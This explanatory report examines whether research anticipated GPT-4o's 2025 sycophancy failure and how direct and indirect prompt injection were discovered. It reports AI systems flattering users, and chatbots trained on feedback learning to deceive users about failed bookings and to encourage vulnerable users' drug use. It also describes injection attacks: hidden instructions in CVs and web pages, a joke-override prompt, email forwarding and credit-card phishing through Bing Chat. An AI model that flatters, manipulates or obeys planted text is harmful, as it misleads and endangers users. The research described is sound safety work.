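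No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers there were also studying related problems, such as a model mirroring its user, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that tests for sycophancy were still being developed, and that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should certainly have had such tests. He also asked what the tests would have shown if the company had run them, which matters because a bad score affects a launch only if somebody is prepared to act on it.

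The update had good scores, but OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert finds the mistake understandable. He estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, nearly all of which looked good in this case, and AI researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling. He rejects the view that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, which he says is surprisingly common among people he knows in the field. The evidence about daily return visits is consistent with his position, because a company that selects the version people return to most can end up with a flattering one without anyone intending it.

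### Why the trial misled OpenAI and the public did not

The A/B test was the check that most resembled real use, and OpenAI decided to release the update because of its results. The people who judged the update correctly were employees who had talked to the model before launch. This is some evidence against the view that contact with real users is the best test of a model.

OpenAI's error was to treat approval as evidence that the model was good for its users. A bigger trial would not have helped, because if people tend to rate flattering answers highly, asking more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading preference. The test may even have measured that preference correctly. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior at OpenAI, said after the rollback that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-filled version, especially for brainstorming.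 The complaints do not show that most people disliked the update, since they came from those Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users.

The full release quickly gave OpenAI a different kind of evidence than its A/B tests had. People in an A/B test could press a button or choose between two answers, and the company looked at the totals. After the release, users could describe what was wrong, post the conversation and see whether others had noticed the same thing. Some then deliberately tried to make the model say something ridiculous, which is a form of red teaming. A smaller trial that invited written comments could produce much of this, and OpenAI later proposed something similar. But a private trial would not have caused the public embarrassment that made the problem urgent.

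Deployment also helped cause the fault. OpenAI wanted to learn from ChatGPT users, so it used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as a reward in training, and the next version was worse. This result runs against the usual argument for iterative deployment, which assumes that user feedback makes the next version safer.

Public use was also much slower to expose milder sycophancy. In his post of 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, so the problem predated HH. OpenAI went back to GG, which it had released in late March and which had been in use for about a month without causing a comparable scandal. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was still sycophantic, as does To Vima. The company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science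 and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but the company did not see how widespread such conversations were.

Users may be good at catching flattery only when it is crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote at the time, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected flattery from later systems to be harder to detect.

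### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's most important promise in its post of 2 May was that its safety review would formally treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and give feedback, and publish the known limitations of each update. In its first explanation, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

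Some of this had happened by August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-4o's successor, reports measurements of sycophancy from before and during early use. OpenAI scored the models' answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad response, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of the main model, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o in answers to free users and 75 percent less common in answers to paying users.

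The second measurement corrected a failure from April, because OpenAI's A/B test now checked the answers for sycophancy as well as measuring whether people liked them. The fixed test and the sample from real use also agreed, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real. The size of the problem remains unclear, though, because the company published only the relative change. A fall of 69 percent could mean that sycophantic answers went from 10 in 100 to about 3 in 100, or from 10 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. The section also doesn't explain the scale of the offline score or give a score that would have stopped the launch.

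Another difficulty is that OpenAI made the improvement by scoring answers for sycophancy during training and using the score as a reward signal. This is a more direct remedy than a new system prompt, which OpenAI acknowledged has less effect on a model's answers, but a model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scoring method detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that making sycophancy less blatant was a large short-term improvement, but warns that training against one visible fault may make it subtler and so more dangerous. The two sets of figures can't rule this out, because a scoring method that misses subtle flattery will miss it in real conversations as well as in the fixed test.

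OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after users who had grown attached to it protested. The company later set its retirement for 13 February 2026.

OpenAI's later system cards put more emphasis on related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced new tests, including for emotional reliance. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also replayed past conversations through the model to estimate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. The company estimated, for example, that about 0.056 percent of the model's replies might break its harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. The GPT-5 figures for sycophancy did not include an absolute rate like this.

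OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), the card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still have been testing for it internally, but the card doesn't show whether the 2025 improvement lasted. It does include scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, from long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad responses.

With one of those scores, OpenAI faced a choice similar to the one it had faced in April 2025. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7 percent of the previous default model's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, but only 90.1 percent of one new model's did. The company called the decline statistically significant. But it had seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm during its online experiments, so it released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results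 disagreed. It had more reason to trust the online evidence this time, because it had looked for harmful responses rather than signs that users were pleased. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult and did not represent ordinary use. Even so, OpenAI had again put reassuring results from real users ahead of a warning from a pre-release test, and it left part of the checking until after the launch.

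## Had earlier research predicted sycophancy?

Researchers had been writing about the cause of the GPT-4o problem since 2021. The earliest predictions concerned systems far more powerful than a chatbot, and later experiments increasingly resembled what OpenAI did. Developers have since replaced the models studied in 2022 and 2023, but the results show what a developer could have known before the update.

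### From a thought experiment to multiple-choice tests

In September 2021, Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compared people training an AI model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge the candidates only by how they behave in a trial. "Saints" want to help, "Schemers" have plans of their own, and "Sycophants" do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. People sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, so training on their approval can produce a model that pursues only approval.

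This is the right mechanism, but Cotra was writing about powerful future systems and thought the odd behaviour of existing ones was harmless so far. Her examples include an AI financial adviser that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and a biotechnology model that secretly releases germs so it can quickly supply the cure. A reader in 2021 could not have predicted from her essay that a chatbot would soon praise bad business plans.

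Cotra did raise two questions about learning from deployment. She noted that optimists expect many chances to practise on milder versions of the problem, while pessimists expect few on its hardest parts, such as deliberate deception. She also doubted that punishing a model for sycophancy would reliably stop it, because the model might only learn to hide the behaviour better. Critics raised the same worry four years later, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 against visible flattery.

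The first large experiment came in December 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Ethan Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's internal models multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language research, each preceded by an imaginary user's short biography that hinted at an opinion. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perez's team found that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, repeated the user's opinion more often. RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

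Perez's team also found similar sycophancy in models that had received no RLHF. They suggested that models pick it up from internet text, where people often talk to others who share their views. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), an Alignment Forum post, disputed this. It tested OpenAI's base models, which have had no post-training, on the language-research questions. One of them, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Two of OpenAI's models with further training showed clear sycophancy.

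One of the 2022 paper's authors suggested that the two sides had measured agreement differently, but switching to the paper's measure hardly changed the results. Copying Anthropic's wording more closely raised davinci's figure only to 56.7 percent. The discussion did not settle why the companies' models differed. The reason matters for prevention because a developer can change its own rewards much more easily than it can change how people talk online.

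Wei and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, repeated the test in August 2023 on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised sycophancy by 19.8 percent, and going to 540 billion raised it another 10.0 percent. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised sycophancy by an average of 26.0 percent in the smallest model. The researchers thought this training might not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

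The next test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which no one could consider a matter of opinion. When the user expressed no view, all but the smallest of the instruction-tuned models rejected the sums almost every time. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree too. A lack of knowledge can't explain this change, because the larger models had rejected the same sums when the user expressed no view.

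Wei and colleagues found a partial remedy that took little compute. They generated training examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, and removed the claims that the model could not already judge correctly. Training the largest model on these examples took about six hours on 512 chips. Across the four models, answers that echoed the user's opinion fell by 4.7 to 10.0 percent. The larger models also almost stopped accepting false sums, but the smallest got worse and accepted all of them.

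Wei and colleagues wrote in a footnote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. A developer who read only that paper could have concluded that the problem affected research models and that commercial training had already dealt with it.

### Sycophancy in released assistants

Two months later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five released assistants: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. The assistants had to write free answers in more realistic situations than the earlier multiple-choice questions had offered. There were four tests:

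- **Feedback**: the user asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, and sometimes adds that they wrote it, like it or dislike it. The assistants praised work more when the user liked it or had written it, and less when the user disliked it.
- **Being challenged**: the user answers a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions.
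- **Suggested answers**: the user mentions a possible answer but admits to being unsure. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- **Repeated mistakes**: the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

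All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A person had already chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. For answers A and B, let φᵢ be +1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The researchers estimated the probability that a person prefers A as σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ), where αᵢ is the weight of feature i and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

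This simple formula predicted 71.3 percent of choices that the researchers had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. RLHF uses a preference model to score answers in place of human raters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of approval, though not always the best. Its effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance of approval by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness.

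Sharma and colleagues also tested how raters respond when agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. Claude 2's preference model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. That figure exaggerates the bias, because the endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no details. The explained correction usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so flattery probably affected them less than it would a user who did.

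The evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model reduced some forms of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were one cause among several, which is about as much as their results support.

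By the end of 2023, anyone could download tests for sycophancy in commercial chatbots, and researchers had a plausible explanation for it. The experiments had not yet shown what would happen if a company used its customers' ratings as a reward.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues published that experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update. They imitated a company that repeatedly releases a chatbot, collects ratings and retrains it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests.

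In each round, the chatbot talked to a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Since real users rate only a few of their conversations, the researchers treated only the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and used the new version in the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from individual examples marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs data better than ordinary RLHF, which needs people to compare two answers to the same prompt.

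The experiments had four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
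| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers had expected the original safety training to make the chatbot less likely to produce harmful replies by chance. But small random differences between replies were enough for the behaviour to develop, because training strengthened whichever version the simulated users liked better.

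At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore made most therapy users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described those in the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users were 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating nearly everyone else properly.

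In one comparison, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks a chatbot whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. After training in which 10 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot urged him to take the drug when its notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but it answered the same message by encouraging him to stay clean when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

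The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even without a description of their weakness. In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable, and the researchers varied the clues that distinguished them from the rest. When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to exploit the vulnerable users even faster than it had learned to exploit users labelled gullible. When the opening messages were identical, it had to identify vulnerable users during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

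Williams and colleagues then ran the feedback and suggested-answer tests that Sharma's team had published, along with a standard test for toxic language. The scores often did not change, even for chatbots whose users had all rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. General tests do not trigger behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the model was safe.

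The obvious remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it mostly replaced lies about bookings with attempts to steer users away from making them. A model judge could recognise the cruder faults afterwards, but it needed conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually don't have.

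Simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The language models playing them may have rewarded things that people would not. The situations were also artificial, because the booking tool always failed and users who tried something harmful had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation could emerge, not how often it would. They argued that testing the same loop on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cited a user study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

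The models were also small. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest of these had only 27 billion parameters. Most of the conversations had one or two turns, and training on longer ones, up to ten turns, was too unstable to be informative. In the main experiments, user approval was the only reward, whereas at OpenAI it was one signal among several.

Even so, this work counts as a genuine prediction because it named a mechanism (thumbs ratings used as a reward) and the conditions under which it should cause harm (some users approve of bad advice). Williams and colleagues did not advocate training on user feedback and hoped their results would count against it, but they expected companies to do it anyway for financial reasons.

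While writing the paper, the researchers also realised that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases came before the experiment and were an early hint of the problem, though the researchers did not establish that the training had caused them.

### What the research did not predict

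The GPT-4o update was in some ways less subtle than the failure that Williams and colleagues had produced, in which a chatbot harmed a small minority of users and looked normal to everyone else. GPT-4o flattered so many people so extravagantly that strangers compared screenshots. If it had also learned to treat a few vulnerable users differently, the public reaction might not have exposed this, because nobody would have had a reason to compare those conversations with ordinary ones.

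Earlier research had mostly measured whether a model changed its answer to suit the user, and had rarely studied the gushing style. Sharma's feedback test compares a model's comments on a text when the user likes it and when the user dislikes it. A chatbot that calls everything genius, whatever the user thinks of it, shows no difference and gets a perfect score. The test in which users challenge a correct answer might have detected the update's readiness to agree, but a model that was only enthusiastic could have passed it.

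Researchers had not predicted the scale either. None of the experiments estimated how often ordinary people would encounter sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Williams and colleagues expressly declined to give an estimate.

Earlier experiments had also not combined the changes that OpenAI blamed, which included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, new data and a memory feature. Sharma's results gave a general warning, since they showed that a preference model's effect depended on how the developer trained against it. But predicting how OpenAI's changes would interact would have required details of its training that outsiders did not have.

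Users' reactions were partly predictable from earlier research. The preference data suggested that people would like agreement a little more than they should, which fits the A/B test. It did not suggest that many would then ridicule the same model, or that others would protest when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o.

### Whether human preferences are to blame

The idea that people teach chatbots to flatter by rewarding agreement has since lost some support. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues dated October 2026, counts only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Other agreement is often right, because a chatbot should confirm a true claim and respect a genuine preference. An automatic grader judges whether agreement is inappropriate, and it matched the majority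 view of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 examples.

The study examined three collections of human choices between two answers, and the grader scored how agreeable each answer was. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. Measured as a share of pairs, the gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. The two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved agreement.

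These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues had also found a small effect, alongside a preference for truth, and in both studies people rewarded agreement in HH-RLHF. The Meta study mainly weakens the broader claim that people prefer flattery. Earlier work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise, also found that preferred answers were slightly but significantly more sycophantic in four datasets.

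One result in the Meta study still counts against user ratings. When a user made a false or unjustified claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The figure was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most similar to ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs button, because they are real users choosing what they personally like. Developers therefore have reason to check whose approval they are using and on which subjects. The results don't show that training on approval is safe, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three datasets.

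The Meta researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to study another possible cause. Developers increasingly let an AI judge score answers against written criteria, and criteria for good qualities can reward agreement by accident. When the researchers asked a model to write criteria for "social harmony", for example, it included an instruction to avoid contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They chose 20 values likely to have this effect and, for each, trained one version of the model to favour the value and another to favour its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent in the first group and 36.9 percent in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction of the difference varied. A developer could therefore make a model more sycophantic without human ratings, though the effect was modest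 even for values picked to produce it.

### What a chatbot knows about its user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from personal information. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement, each from the point of view of an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

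Two comparisons suggest that the personal content caused the rise. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. A long conversation with personal content raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different person. The profile's effect also shrank when a long conversation separated it from the message. Shomik Jain and colleagues, whose 2026 work the Meta study cites, also found that memory profiles and earlier conversation often increase agreement.

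The April 2025 update changed how ChatGPT used memories. OpenAI had no evidence then that memory had a broad effect on sycophancy, but the Meta experiment makes such an effect more plausible. The experiment doesn't establish that memory contributed in April 2025, because its profiles were synthetic and its messages deliberately difficult, while ChatGPT's real memories may be sparse or irrelevant.

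### What sycophancy does to people

Until recently, most experiments measured what models do but not how it affects users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They examined social sycophancy, in which a chatbot approves of the user's conduct, which can happen without any factual error. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal behaviour.

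In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Reddit commenters may be blunter than a friend would be, which may explain part of the gap.

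The researchers also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, registering their plans in advance to make it harder to pick out favourable results later. After a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. They also trusted the chatbot more, and Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives companies an incentive to keep it sycophantic. The increased trust helps explain how a version that was worse for people could do better in an A/B test. The experiments measured what participants were willing to do after a brief exchange, so they don't show whether months of use damage real relationships.

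Cheng and colleagues first released these findings in October 2025, about five months after the rollback, so OpenAI could not have used them in April. The findings added to what researchers knew. They came from controlled experiments, although public attention to GPT-4o may have encouraged such research.

### Was knowledge missing, or a release criterion?

OpenAI knew enough to test for sycophancy before the update. An explanation of sycophancy had been public since 2021, suitable tests since 2022 and 2023, and research that closely imitated the risky training step since November 2024. But OpenAI had not built any of this into its launch process.

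Anthropic's researchers had done much of the early work on sycophancy, but knowing about the problem didn't prevent it in the company's own models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in long conversations. But developers can influence the behaviour. 404 Media reported on a 2026 study in which researchers in New York and London simulated a user with signs of delusion and found that the risk differed among five chatbots from four companies.

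A release criterion based on scores from the published 2023 tests might have let the update through, since those tests could miss indiscriminate praise and had already failed to detect targeted manipulation. OpenAI would have needed either a new test or a rule that let staff delay a release if they disliked the model's behaviour. The rule required no further research because, according to employees, the Model Behavior team had recognised the problem before launch.

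OpenAI therefore mainly lacked a release criterion for sycophancy. It promised one on 2 May 2025, eight days after the rollout began and more than three years after Cotra's essay. It published figures from real conversations only in August. Public use did show how extravagant the flattery could become and how strongly people would object. Those objections made OpenAI act on a problem that researchers in its field had already described.

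## How was indirect prompt injection discovered?

Unlike sycophancy, which develops when training rewards the wrong answers, prompt injection is usually deliberate, and it exploits the way language models process text. In the direct form, a person using an application types text that overrides the developer's instructions to the model. In the indirect form, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and another person's assistant follows them when it processes that material, even if that person only asked for a summary.

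### Why a model can mistake text for a command

Before each reply, an application built on a language model usually combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any text the software has fetched, such as search results. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. A candidate can hide a sentence in the CV instructing the model to approve it. The recruiter regards the whole CV as data, but the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

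Security specialists knew a similar flaw from databases. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type something that ends the username and adds a new command, perhaps to delete a table. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard remedy, a parameterised query, sends the command and the username separately, so the database never treats the username as a command.

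Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared prompt injection to SQL injection and hoped for a remedy like the parameterised query, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, and that attacks in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought such a remedy would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build for the language models of the time.

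The comparison with SQL injection fails because a database has fixed rules for what counts as a command, while a language model has only learned tendencies to follow some text and ignore other text. Whether an attack works therefore depends partly on chance. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022), who worked at the security firm NCC Group, tried six wordings of the same attack on GPT-3, and four worked. Selvi added that an attack that fails once may succeed if repeated.

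David C prefers a comparison with another old problem, the confused deputy, in which a program with extensive permissions misuses them for someone who lacks them. Suppose an office printing service can read every file, and an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll asks it to print the payroll. If the service checks only its own permissions, it will print it. An assistant that can open private files and also reads email from strangers is open to similar misuse. A programmer can fix the printing service by making it check who is asking, but a language model can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable".

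### The direct form becomes public

Preamble, an AI security company, found the direct form of prompt injection while using GPT-3 to sort text into categories, and called it "command injection". It reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble kept the report private at first, as security researchers often do to give a company time to respond.

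The public learned of the flaw four months later. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted an example in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and write a joke instead. GPT-3 wrote the joke, even after he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the following day. Preamble published its own account on 22 September.

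On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post mentioning remote work. Users got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. Selvi wrote that people mostly did this for fun. The attacks came close to indirect prompt injection because the bot took instructions from strangers' public posts, but it had no private information to give away and was not acting for anyone the attackers wanted to harm.

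GPT-3's release made these discoveries possible by letting outsiders probe the model. Ordinary use contributed little, since Preamble and Goodside found the flaw by experimenting, and the people who attacked the Twitter bot repeated a trick that was already public.

### An earlier model that read the web

Willison and Selvi wrote about text that a user submits. The indirect form requires a model that reads material from other sources, and OpenAI had built one in 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web with Bing, follow links and quote the pages it found.

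Their paper has a section on the risks of live web access, but it deals with what the model might do to the web. If the model could fill in forms, for example, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and training might reinforce this. Nakano and colleagues thought the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links. They argued that developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models access to the web.

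*WebGPT* also reported that the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. The paper treated web pages as evidence that could be wrong. It doesn't count as a prediction of indirect prompt injection, because it describes neither an attacker nor how a page could take control of the model. Three years later, *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, correctly judged that WebGPT had no defence against an attacker who tried to replace its goal, and that nothing cleaned the web content before the model read it.

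Other research had come closer to the mechanism. Willison linked to work on "universal adversarial triggers", which are strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output regardless of the surrounding text. But that work did not describe someone putting an ordinary sentence on a web page for another person's assistant to read.

### How Greshake and colleagues found the indirect form

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine with Bing Chat, a chatbot that searched the web and read the results before answering. Sixteen days later, *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection.

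The researchers discovered it with a mock-up rather than by attacking Bing Chat. The mock-up was a chat application that used an OpenAI model and had tools to search, open web pages, send email and read an address book. Each tool returned material that the researchers had prepared, so the model couldn't reach any real system. They acknowledged that they lacked access to many real products and could not verify whether those were vulnerable. In two small checks of real products, ChatGPT followed an instruction in the middle of an article they had asked it to read, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, picked up a misleading pattern from another open file.

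In one demonstration on the mock-up, a short instruction hidden in an encyclopedia article made the assistant fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The short instruction made up only 1.8 percent of the text the model was processing. In other demonstrations, the assistant forwarded a malicious email to everyone in the address book, checked an attacker's server for new instructions, or saved an instruction in its memory and followed it again in a later session. Some attacks worked poorly. For example, when told to coax users into giving their real names, the assistant often failed to ask or to pass the name on. The researchers expected better models to follow such instructions more reliably.

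After releasing the paper, the researchers gained access to Bing Chat and found that the techniques worked there, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. With the user's permission, Bing Chat could read the page open in the browser, so hidden text on that page could affect the chatbot without the user asking about the page or noticing the text. The text made the chatbot ask for the user's name, email address and credit card details. Microsoft replied that the technique worked only in a preview version of its Edge browser and that the company was taking action to protect customers.

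In May, a revised version of *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) added more tests. The researchers got Bing Chat to direct users to fraudulent pages, summarise search results wrongly and slant its answers politically. They also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden instructions, but followed the same instructions when they came from a web page. Microsoft had evidently expected attacks to come from the user.

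The revised paper also says that the team built the mock-ups as models of future applications before Bing Chat and all similar products launched. This claim is too broad, since GitHub Copilot already existed, but it is plausible for Bing Chat because the first paper came out so soon after Bing Chat's launch.

An incident in ordinary use had pointed to the flaw in February 2023, when a user who had written a critical post about Bing Chat asked the chatbot to look him up. It found the post, and its replies became hostile. Greshake and colleagues cited this as an accidental injection, because text from the web had changed the chatbot's behaviour even though nobody had planted an instruction. They then asked what an attacker could do deliberately.

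Greshake and colleagues had explained the mechanism and demonstrated the main attacks before testing Bing Chat, without needing reports from victims. The accidental incident was a useful clue, and Bing Chat's release helped mainly by providing a real target. The researchers could then confirm that the attacks worked outside a mock-up, and they learned details they couldn't have known before, such as the chatbot's access to open pages.

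### What later products revealed

In their May 2023 paper, Greshake and colleagues warned that an attacker could email instructions to an assistant with access to private data. They mentioned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, as a product starting to process messages automatically. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an attack of this kind, which they called EchoLeak, worked on Copilot.

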